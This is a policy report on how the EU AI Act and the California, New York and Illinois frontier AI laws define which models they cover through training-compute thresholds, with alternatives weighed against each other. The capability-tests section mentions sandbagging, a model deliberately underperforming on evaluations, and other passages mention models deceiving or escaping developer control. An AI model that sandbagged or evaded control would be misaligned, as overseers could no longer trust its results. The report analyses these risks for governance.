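# Keeping the scope of AI safety laws current as training methods change

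## How AI safety laws decide which systems they cover

A few laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which people use for writing, programming, research and much else. Depending on the law, a developer may have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to a public agency or pay for an outside audit. Each law also needs a coverage rule to determine which models or developers have those duties. Most coverage rules in force use a single quantity, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These laws set a compute threshold above which their duties apply.

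Compute thresholds have been used in AI regulation for only a few years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, traces the first working threshold to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold one-tenth as high. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold the same year, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California enacted a milder law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed with nearly identical definitions.

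Training methods change faster than these laws do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each computing operation, including through kinds of training that mattered little when legislators set their compute thresholds. A fixed threshold can therefore burden developers of models that raise no concern and miss some models that should.

### What the rule has to do

A law about hiring software or medical devices can define its subject by its use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, starts with the term "foundation model", which means a model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. That definition alone would cover many harmless models, including ones that a university group can afford to train.

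Harm is also a poor test of which models a law should cover, because the duties are meant to apply before any harm can be observed. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Yet the law applies even to a person who has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power. The test therefore has to rely on something a developer can work out before the model exists. Training compute meets that requirement because a developer has to plan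 and pay for the chips anyway.

How accurate a coverage rule needs to be depends on what it triggers. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve as an initial filter. Under their proposal, crossing a compute threshold alerts regulators to a model and requires the company to study its risks, while closer tests of the model's capabilities determine which safeguards it needs. The American state laws mostly fit this approach. Crossing 10^26 operations triggers disclosure and reporting duties, but none of the three statutes requires a particular technical safeguard because a model crosses that threshold. Covering a model unnecessarily therefore creates some paperwork for its developer, but missing a dangerous one is worse because the authority may not learn that it exists until something goes wrong.

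The state laws also classify developers by revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a risk framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The main civil-penalty clause in each of the three statutes applies only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with less revenue has legal duties but isn't subject to that clause's fines.

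### How developers make a model

A language model starts as an architecture, which is a fixed pattern of calculation, and a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer splits a huge and varied body of text into fragments called tokens and runs them through the model. The model predicts each next token, and every error shifts the parameters slightly. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold much general knowledge about language and the world, but the model is still awkward to use.

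Post-training is all the training that comes after that first large run on general data. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more selective collection, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts at a task instead of examples. Each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect which answers people prefer. Newer forms often use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right.

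Developers also use synthetic data and distillation, neither of which is confined to one of these stages. Synthetic data is training material that models generate, and developers can use it in pre-training or afterwards. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. A count of the computation in the student's own training run leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, possibly by a different company.

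After training, a model uses computation each time it answers a request. This is called inference compute. A single request needs far less compute than a training run, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total for a system with hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A developer can also improve a model's results without further training by letting it work longer on a question before it answers.

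The balance of compute between these stages has shifted since 2024. When legislators were setting the current thresholds, pre-training used nearly all of it. Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training and, apart from one small robotics model, they knew of no case above about 14 per cent. They also cite estimates that post-training enhancements, despite using so little compute, could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

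In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and reported that its results improved with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a comparable method with its R1 model in January 2025 and distilled R1's reasoning into a set of much smaller models. Since then, reinforcement learning and inference compute have probably grown most in importance, followed closely by distillation and synthetic data. Pre-training remains very large, but the 1 per cent figure describes an earlier period, and drafters should not assume it still holds.

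### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit hardware makers use for a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running nonstop at that speed for a week, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips for half a year. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the rated speed.

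Outsiders seldom have a developer's chip records, but they can often estimate the total from two facts about the model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula is an approximation, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those active parameters.

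Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient case because the company disclosed both figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. If post-training had added 14 per cent, the top of the range that Heim and Koessler reported, the total would have been about 4.3 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds. To reach 10^26, Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens, or to use more than one and a half times as much compute in post-training as in pre-training. Post-training on that scale looked unlikely in 2024. It looks much less so now, given the current trend in reinforcement learning, so it matters more which operations count toward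 the total.

Legislators cared about this total because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used in training and the model's loss, a technical score for how wrong its predictions are. As developers increase compute, with parameters and data growing in suitable proportion, loss falls along a smooth curve that small training runs can help to predict. Lower loss tends to bring more ability at practical tasks, but that relationship is much less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and doubt that the model itself changes suddenly, although people often care about all-or-nothing results, such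 as whether a sum is right. Either way, compute seemed a usable proxy for capability, and therefore for risk. As Heim and Koessler stress, however, the scaling curves measured pre-training compute. They therefore give much weaker grounds for counting an operation of reinforcement learning the same as one of pre-training.

### The rules in force or due by January 2027

Four of the five instruments most relevant to this report use training compute to define their scope. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

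California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed her state's law in December 2025, but she objected that the bill lacked specificity and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the law into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally Senate Bill 315.

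The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) leaves the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models it covers, using classified tests of cyber capability instead of a compute threshold. The table includes the order for comparison, although it creates a voluntary arrangement and expressly rules out being read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

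| Law | Measure | Number | Extra conditions | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2), as Heim and Koessler report it | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models only; crossing the number creates a presumption of systemic risk | Act in force August 2024; duties for these models from 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53, California Legislature | Training compute; revenue for the fuller duties | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; more than $500 million a year | Model must be a foundation model; revenue includes affiliates | 1 January 2026 |
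| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus development, deployment or operation at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and the Empire AI consortium | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | As in California | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027; risk framework and yearly outside audit from 1 January 2028 |
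| Executive Order 14409, White House | Advanced cyber capability in classified tests | None in the order; the NSA Director sets the threshold | Developers take part voluntarily | Signed 2 June 2026; tests and framework due by 1 August 2026 |

The threshold in all three states' definitions is 10²⁶ operations, but some plain-text copies lose the superscript and show it as "1026". The excerpt of the statute on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page has this error.

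All three state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" as well as for the original training run. None of them mentions distillation or synthetic data. The laws use the same definition and the same compute threshold, so they have the same weaknesses. If 10^26 stops picking out the right models, it will do so in California, New York and Illinois at once, and correcting one state's law won't change the other two.

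### How a rule goes out of date

A coverage rule can end up covering models that are no longer worth regulating. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, many more companies can afford an amount of compute that was once limited to a few. Heim and Koessler expect this to make a fixed threshold steadily more burdensome for developers and more expensive for regulators. They add that models just above the threshold may prove less dangerous than people feared. Newer models far outperform Llama 3.1 405B, for example, yet a model of the same scale would still meet the European presumption. The European presumption has no revenue test, whereas the one in the American states reduces the problem by giving a small company that crosses the threshold only the lighter duties.

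A compute threshold can also miss models that deserve attention. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that trend holds, a capability that once needed 10^26 operations needs fewer each year, and eventually a model with that capability falls below the threshold. Distillation can produce the same result abruptly. If a hypothetical student model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of a stronger model's output, its own training would take about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate. That is less than a hundredth of the American threshold, however capable the stronger model was.

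The purpose of a law determines which models its compute threshold wrongly covers or misses. Until drafters settle that purpose, they will have trouble saying whether a threshold of 10^26 operations is now too high or too low. If the law is meant to monitor the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the frontier moves. If it is meant to monitor any model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 mostly follows the first approach. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the law calls for yearly advice on keeping the definition at the frontier. In the same findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it left that problem to later legislation. Heim and Koessler also find it unclear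 which way the threshold should move.

Developers can arrange their work to fall outside a law's scope. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are fairly resistant to this, because a developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker and so less risky model. Their argument assumes that the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. It is much weaker if a developer can switch methods, for example by distilling a stronger model or by shifting computation from training to use. Developers can also use their corporate structure to avoid coverage. The state laws address one form of this by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

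Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish deliberate avoidance of a compute threshold from ordinary technical progress, since both leave a capable model below the threshold. Lowering the threshold can make up for gradual gains in efficiency, but a developer who has planned around one threshold can often plan around the next. Preventing that usually requires changing which computation counts toward the threshold and whose computation is included.

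## Choosing what a legal definition should measure

Before deciding which computation to count, a drafter has to decide whether to measure computation at all. A law could instead measure a model's test results, its developer's revenue or spending, or the number of people who use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, lists precedents from other fields. The Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Accessible parts of children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, as measured in a laboratory. The EU's Digital Services Act puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

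The working group recommends choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. A law about catastrophic harm would naturally measure risk itself, and regulators in some industries do this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation rule under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet produce a comparable figure for a general-purpose model, because there is little history to draw on and the range of possible accidents and misuses is enormous. A developer facing a risk limit would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, so a rule about which models the law covers needs a proxy for risk.

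### What a good measure needs

A proxy for risk has to track risk well enough that the models above the legal threshold include most of the worrying ones and few harmless ones. Developers also have to be able to work out the proxy's value for their model before training ends. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a company can hardly follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied.

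Someone other than the developer should be able to check the figure. The working group warns that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether they are in scope, and it cites an earlier AI policy in New York, where outsiders saw little sign of compliance. The measure should also be cheap to apply, because developers and regulators will apply it to many models that turn out to fall outside the law.

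Companies will have a financial stake in the result, so the measure should be hard to manipulate. Heim and Koessler judge this by what a developer gives up to lower the figure. Training with less compute usually produces a weaker model, but a developer may lose nothing by arranging a poor score on a particular benchmark (a standardized test for models).

The measure should also keep working when developers change how they build models. Heim and Koessler partly capture this by rating how often a regulator would have to update each measure. But updating the threshold helps only while the measure still tracks whatever is making models more capable. If the gains start to come from something it doesn't track, no threshold will be right. The California working group therefore wants regulators to have a way to replace the measure as well as revise its threshold.

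No candidate does well on all six tests. The measures closest to risk tend to be slow, expensive and open to dispute, while those that are cheap and available early are crude. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest attaching light, reversible duties to a crude measure and reserving costly duties for a better one.

### Training compute as a first filter

The case for compute is mostly practical. A developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, and companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold leaves most small organisations outside the law. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assume, the computing for a final run cost about $70 million at 10^26 operations and about $7 million at 10^25, excluding staff and experiments.

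Heim and Koessler are much more modest about how well compute tracks risk, calling it a "very crude proxy" and defending it only as a first filter. They point out that the link between loss and capability is loose, and that risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they pay for a full assessment. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to notify someone and run some evaluations, and it may later be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The AI Act also allows a provider to argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. There is no such remedy when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nothing prompts anyone to examine it. The case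 for using compute as a filter therefore depends on few such models existing.

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to both capability and risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, summarises her case. Developers can make a model more capable by removing duplicates from its training data, fine-tuning it, giving it tools or changing its architecture, often with little or no extra training compute. The primer's examples include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performs worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Risk also depends on the content of the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the developer's safety work, and a count of operations measures none of these. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with the birth-weight thresholds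 doctors use for infants, which have a direct and well-evidenced link to harm. It is also concerned that a compute threshold would draw attention away from harms that smaller models already cause. As a developer, Cohere has a commercial interest in which measure the law uses.

The comparison of models is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ranks them by parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. A model with 8 billion parameters would use as much compute as one with 180 billion if its developer trained it on 22.5 times as many tokens, and developers do train small models on very large amounts of text. The smaller model was also newer. The example mainly supports the claim that a given amount of compute produces more capability each year, which makes any fixed threshold go out of date. Heim and Koessler accept that claim, but they object that Hooker's paper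 pays too little attention to the purpose of compute thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. If exceeding a threshold only means that a developer must examine a model more closely, some errors are tolerable.

They were less successful in predicting how the link between compute and risk would weaken, because they expected any shift to be gradual. Alongside o1, OpenAI released a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and that it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 line in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training is ending, with serious consequences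 for rules that assume it will continue. Compute is still useful as a measure, since developers still use enormous amounts of it on their best models. But models below the line can no longer be presumed weak, at least in some subjects that matter for safety, such as coding.

In Europe, the argument rests on technological neutrality, the principle that a law should pursue its aim without favouring one technical way of doing things. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), argues that the AI Act started out this way, with a broad definition of an AI system and duties that depended on its use. Then ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and legislators added a separate regime for general-purpose models that included a compute threshold. The paper argues that this threshold treats one route to capability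 as if it were the only one. A smaller model distilled from a large one may inherit many of its risks and still fall below the threshold. The paper adds that a simple number leads companies and officials to argue about whether a model meets it when they should be asking whether the model is dangerous. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper.

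The European Commission considers it infeasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. It prefers compute because a single figure reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Meyers and colleagues concede that the compute threshold got the law started and avoided long disputes over vaguer criteria. They expect officials to need it less as they gain experience, especially if only a manageable number of companies build such models. That seems right, and it supports giving an expert office more discretion over time, but a developer planning next year's training run still needs a figure it can calculate itself.

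*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reaches a similar conclusion. It advises against using compute alone and suggests that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive initial screen. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Those who addressed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged that the thresholds have significant flaws.

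### Capability tests and how they age

A test of what a model can do measures something closer to the risks the law is meant to reduce. A regulator worried about cyberattacks, for example, can check whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds as the main way to decide when a developer needs stronger safeguards. It is harder to use these thresholds to decide whether the law applies at all.

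Timing is one difficulty, because developers can only test a model once it exists in some form, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of capability highly unreliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous tendencies such as deception arise, they will probably do so during training, when they are hardest to assess. A law that applied only after a bad test result would come too late to govern the training run that produced the model.

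Test results are also much less stable than a measurement of lead in a toy. Slight changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers, and results also depend on whether the tester has fine-tuned the model, given it tools or allowed it a long time to think. A weak result may mean only that the tester did not try hard enough, so it is very difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. Even for ordinary mathematics, researchers use several competing benchmarks. A statute that set a passing score would have to specify the test, the instructions, the tools and the thinking time, and each choice could change which models the law covers.

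A developer who wants a low score can choose tests on which its model does badly, or train the model to do badly on a known test while keeping the underlying ability. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and they study whether a model might do it without its developer's involvement. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on these companies for much of what it knows about the risks.

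Capability benchmarks may also become outdated quickly, as Heim and Koessler warn. Suppose a legislature passed a law covering models that scored above 50 per cent on a very hard mathematics test, at a time when the best model scored 5 per cent. The threshold would seem distant, perhaps too distant to matter. If models then improved until the best of them solved nearly every problem, the threshold would be well behind the frontier. The test would also be saturated, meaning it had almost no room left to distinguish the best model from a better one. Compute thresholds go out of date too, but a regulator can always raise them because a count of operations has no maximum, whereas a saturated test has to be replaced.

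A drafter also has to allow for changes to the test. If its maintainers corrected or removed faulty problems, scores from before and after the change would come from slightly different tests. If the statute didn't specify a version, a court would have to decide which one the legislature meant. Specifying a version would avoid that problem but lock in the errors. A mathematics score is also an indirect measure of danger, so the legislature would have to explain why it should bring a developer under a safety law.

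A law can avoid some of this by naming an ability and letting an authority choose and replace the tests for it, as the 2026 White House order does for cyber capability. However, this makes the law's application less predictable. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models using criteria it has not specified. If so, developers cannot know in advance what will block a release, and outsiders have no way to check whether officials treat all developers alike.

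### Measuring performance against a 2024 model

The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 tried to combine the two approaches. It covered models that performed like one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Whether a model was covered depended on its performance, but the level of performance was defined by compute.

Such a rule is attractive because it would update itself. If algorithms kept improving at the pace mentioned earlier, equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, the required compute would halve four times in three years. A developer in 2027 could then match the 2024 model with about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below even the European threshold, but the draft rule would still have covered the new model, whether the developer used distillation, reinforcement learning or a new architecture. With such a rule, a legislature that wants to cover every model above a fixed level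 of capability would come close to writing that aim directly into the law.

The draft definition would have been hard to apply. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that probably no existing model had crossed 10^26 operations. Developers would therefore have had to compare their models with one that nobody could test, estimating its performance from smaller models. Two competent teams could have reached different answers.

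Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, the amount of compute that would have produced the same performance without improvements in algorithms. A model might have four times the effective compute of GPT-4. The figure is only meaningful relative to a chosen measure of performance, and researchers have not agreed on one. Loss changes smoothly with compute and is comparatively easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to real-world effects. Benchmarks are closer to those effects, but their scores move in jumps, and using them reintroduces all the problems of prompting, manipulation and saturation. The choice of measure matters because a model like o1-mini could appear equal to a much larger model on a mathematics test but not on a test of general knowledge.

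The developer would also have needed to predict the outcome before training, and an official checking the prediction might have needed access to trade secrets. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now. They think it suits companies better, for example in deciding when to pause a training run for safety tests. With more research, it could become a measure of AI similar to GDP per capita, calculated from a standard basket of benchmarks. A regulator would then have to keep the basket up to date, which would remove much of the appeal of a rule that updates itself.

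A later version of SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The same sum buys more as computing gets cheaper, so the cost condition would have excluded more and more models. The earlier draft's performance rule would have had the opposite effect, extending the law to models trained with less and less compute. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a law follows the frontier or a fixed level of danger, even if nobody debates that question openly.

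### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law target companies instead of models, an approach they call entity-based regulation in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing broadly capable AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing. Once a company is covered, its duties can extend to all its risky activities, whichever model is involved.

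Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A drug changes little after it ships, so regulators approve it product by product. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so regulators apply many of their rules to the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Some of the dangers they list have little to do with the properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method that the company failed to guard, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Dozens or hundreds of small models working together might do what one large model does, even though each used little compute.

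The approach also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. A law that imposes a duty for each new model needs such a definition, which is difficult to write because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their existing models. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and separately before a decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

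A definition based on research spending holds up very well when training methods change, because a company that moves its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning, synthetic data or research on new architectures is still spending the money. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, and think legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. They count only five to ten such firms in the United States. Research spending is a better guide than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory can build a frontier model before it sells anything, and a large retailer can have huge revenue but do hardly any AI research.

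The sample wording is still open to dispute. It counts research aimed at models whose abilities are "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, and a company could argue at length about which projects have that aim. Accountants would have to separate research from the cost of serving customers, which is difficult if a developer uses the same chips and models for both. A company might also split its spending between subsidiaries, although courts and regulators have long experience with that in other industries. These disputes are more familiar than those over what counts as training compute, but they also concern what the definition includes.

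The more serious weakness is that a spending test can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter distilled model's own training would cost only about $600,000, less than a thousandth of the sample spending line. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raises the same concern about company size in general, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organisation with a highly influential model. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as headcount, while a size test can cover large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI.

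Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely among models behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else, and suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. This limits their proposal to supervising the largest developers. It would work badly as the only coverage rule in a law that also aims to prevent a small company from releasing a model that can help make a biological weapon. A compute threshold would also miss a small company's distilled model, so this weakness is no reason to prefer compute.

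### Counting users

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a simple, technology-neutral measure, based on the idea that risk grows with the number of people exposed. They consider it easier to measure than compute and much harder to game, since a company would have to turn customers away to stay below the threshold.

The number of people who use a model is a good measure for some harms, and a law aimed at society's dependence on AI could reasonably start with it. If hospitals, banks and government offices all depend on one model, a fault in it can disrupt all of them, however much compute its developer used. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk that a model will be stolen before release or escape its developer's control, as Heim and Koessler point out. A model could also aid a biological attack without having many users. The figure becomes available only after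 release, so it wouldn't work for the American state laws, which already apply during training. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, may never learn how many users they have.

### Combining measures

A legal definition can require both a certain amount of compute and a certain revenue, or accept either one. Requiring both spares small companies but leaves out any model that falls short on either measure. Accepting either one covers more models, including more harmless ones. The American state laws use compute alone for the basic duties and add the revenue test for the fuller ones. Many of those duties concern the company's general practices, so the laws resemble a hybrid in which training one large model brings the whole developer under supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this hybrid a sensible intermediate step. None of the three laws provides a way to cover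 a low-compute model because it has a dangerous capability.

Heim and Koessler favour a two-stage approach that selects models by compute and then tests their capabilities. This uses each measure where it performs best, but models below the compute threshold are never tested. Covering them requires another criterion that can bring a model under the law on its own. For the largest developers, this could be the company's spending. For a small developer, it would probably have to be evidence of a dangerous ability, judged by an authority, because an automatic rule based on test scores would be so easy to manipulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider something similar for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities, but they advise caution while experts disagree about what counts as evidence. The AI Act already has a compute presumption and also lets the Commission classify a model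 using other criteria in Annex XIII.

Heim and Koessler ranked eleven possible measures in 2024 and rated training compute highly resistant to circumvention. Its rating in the following table is lower because distillation and reinforcement learning have made it easier to reduce counted compute without a matching loss of capability.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Known before training ends | Outsiders can check it | Cheap to apply | Hard to manipulate | Survives a change of method |
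|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well since o1 | Yes | Yes, with help from compute providers | Yes | Moderately; switching methods can lower the count | Poorly |
| Capability test results | Fairly well for the abilities tested | No, except for early versions | Only with access to the model | No | No | Yes, but the tests need replacing |
| Performance equal to a 2024 model | As well as the chosen test does | Only as a forecast | With difficulty | No | No, if it relies on benchmarks | Yes, while the chosen test remains useful |
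| Developer's revenue | Weakly | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Yes | Moderately, if affiliates count | Yes |
| Developer's spending on AI research | Well for leading companies, badly for small ones | Yes | Yes, by audit | Moderately | Moderately, if affiliates count | Yes |
| Number of users | Well for accidents and dependence, badly for theft or loss of control | No | Partly; hardly at all for open models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
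| Compute first, then capability tests | Better than compute alone, but only above the line | Yes for coverage, no for the later duties | Yes for compute, harder for the tests | Yes at first, costly afterwards | Moderately | Poorly, unless there is another way into the law |

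## Deciding which computation counts towards the threshold

A model's legal status can depend on which computation is counted. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the European threshold of 10^25. Leaving out only the reinforcement learning reduces the total to 8 × 10^24, and leaving out only the synthetic data reduces it to 9.5 × 10^24, both below the threshold.

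Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. According to Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, this includes computation used for methods meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give the details. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers.

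The European Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines at any time, so anyone using them should check for a newer version. At the start of May 2026, the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models. But it describes the same criterion as the 2025 text, so the dates look like mistakes rather than evidence of a revision. The firm also summarises the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, and lists no change to how the Act counts compute.

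California, New York and Illinois put their counting rules in statute. The total must include computation from the original training run and from later modifications, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The word "include" allows other items to count, but the definitions don't name any. The following table compares these definitions with the Commission's guidelines.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | State definitions, for the 10^26 threshold |
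|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | Counts, because it directly changes the parameters | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | Not named; probably counts under the general rule | Not separated from the rest of reinforcement learning |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts | Excluded | Not mentioned |
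| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that fail | Excluded if they contribute only lessons for people | Not mentioned |
| Merging models | The training of all the combined parameters counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |

For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission uses a figure of 10^23 FLOP and counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider may therefore have two correct totals for the same model.

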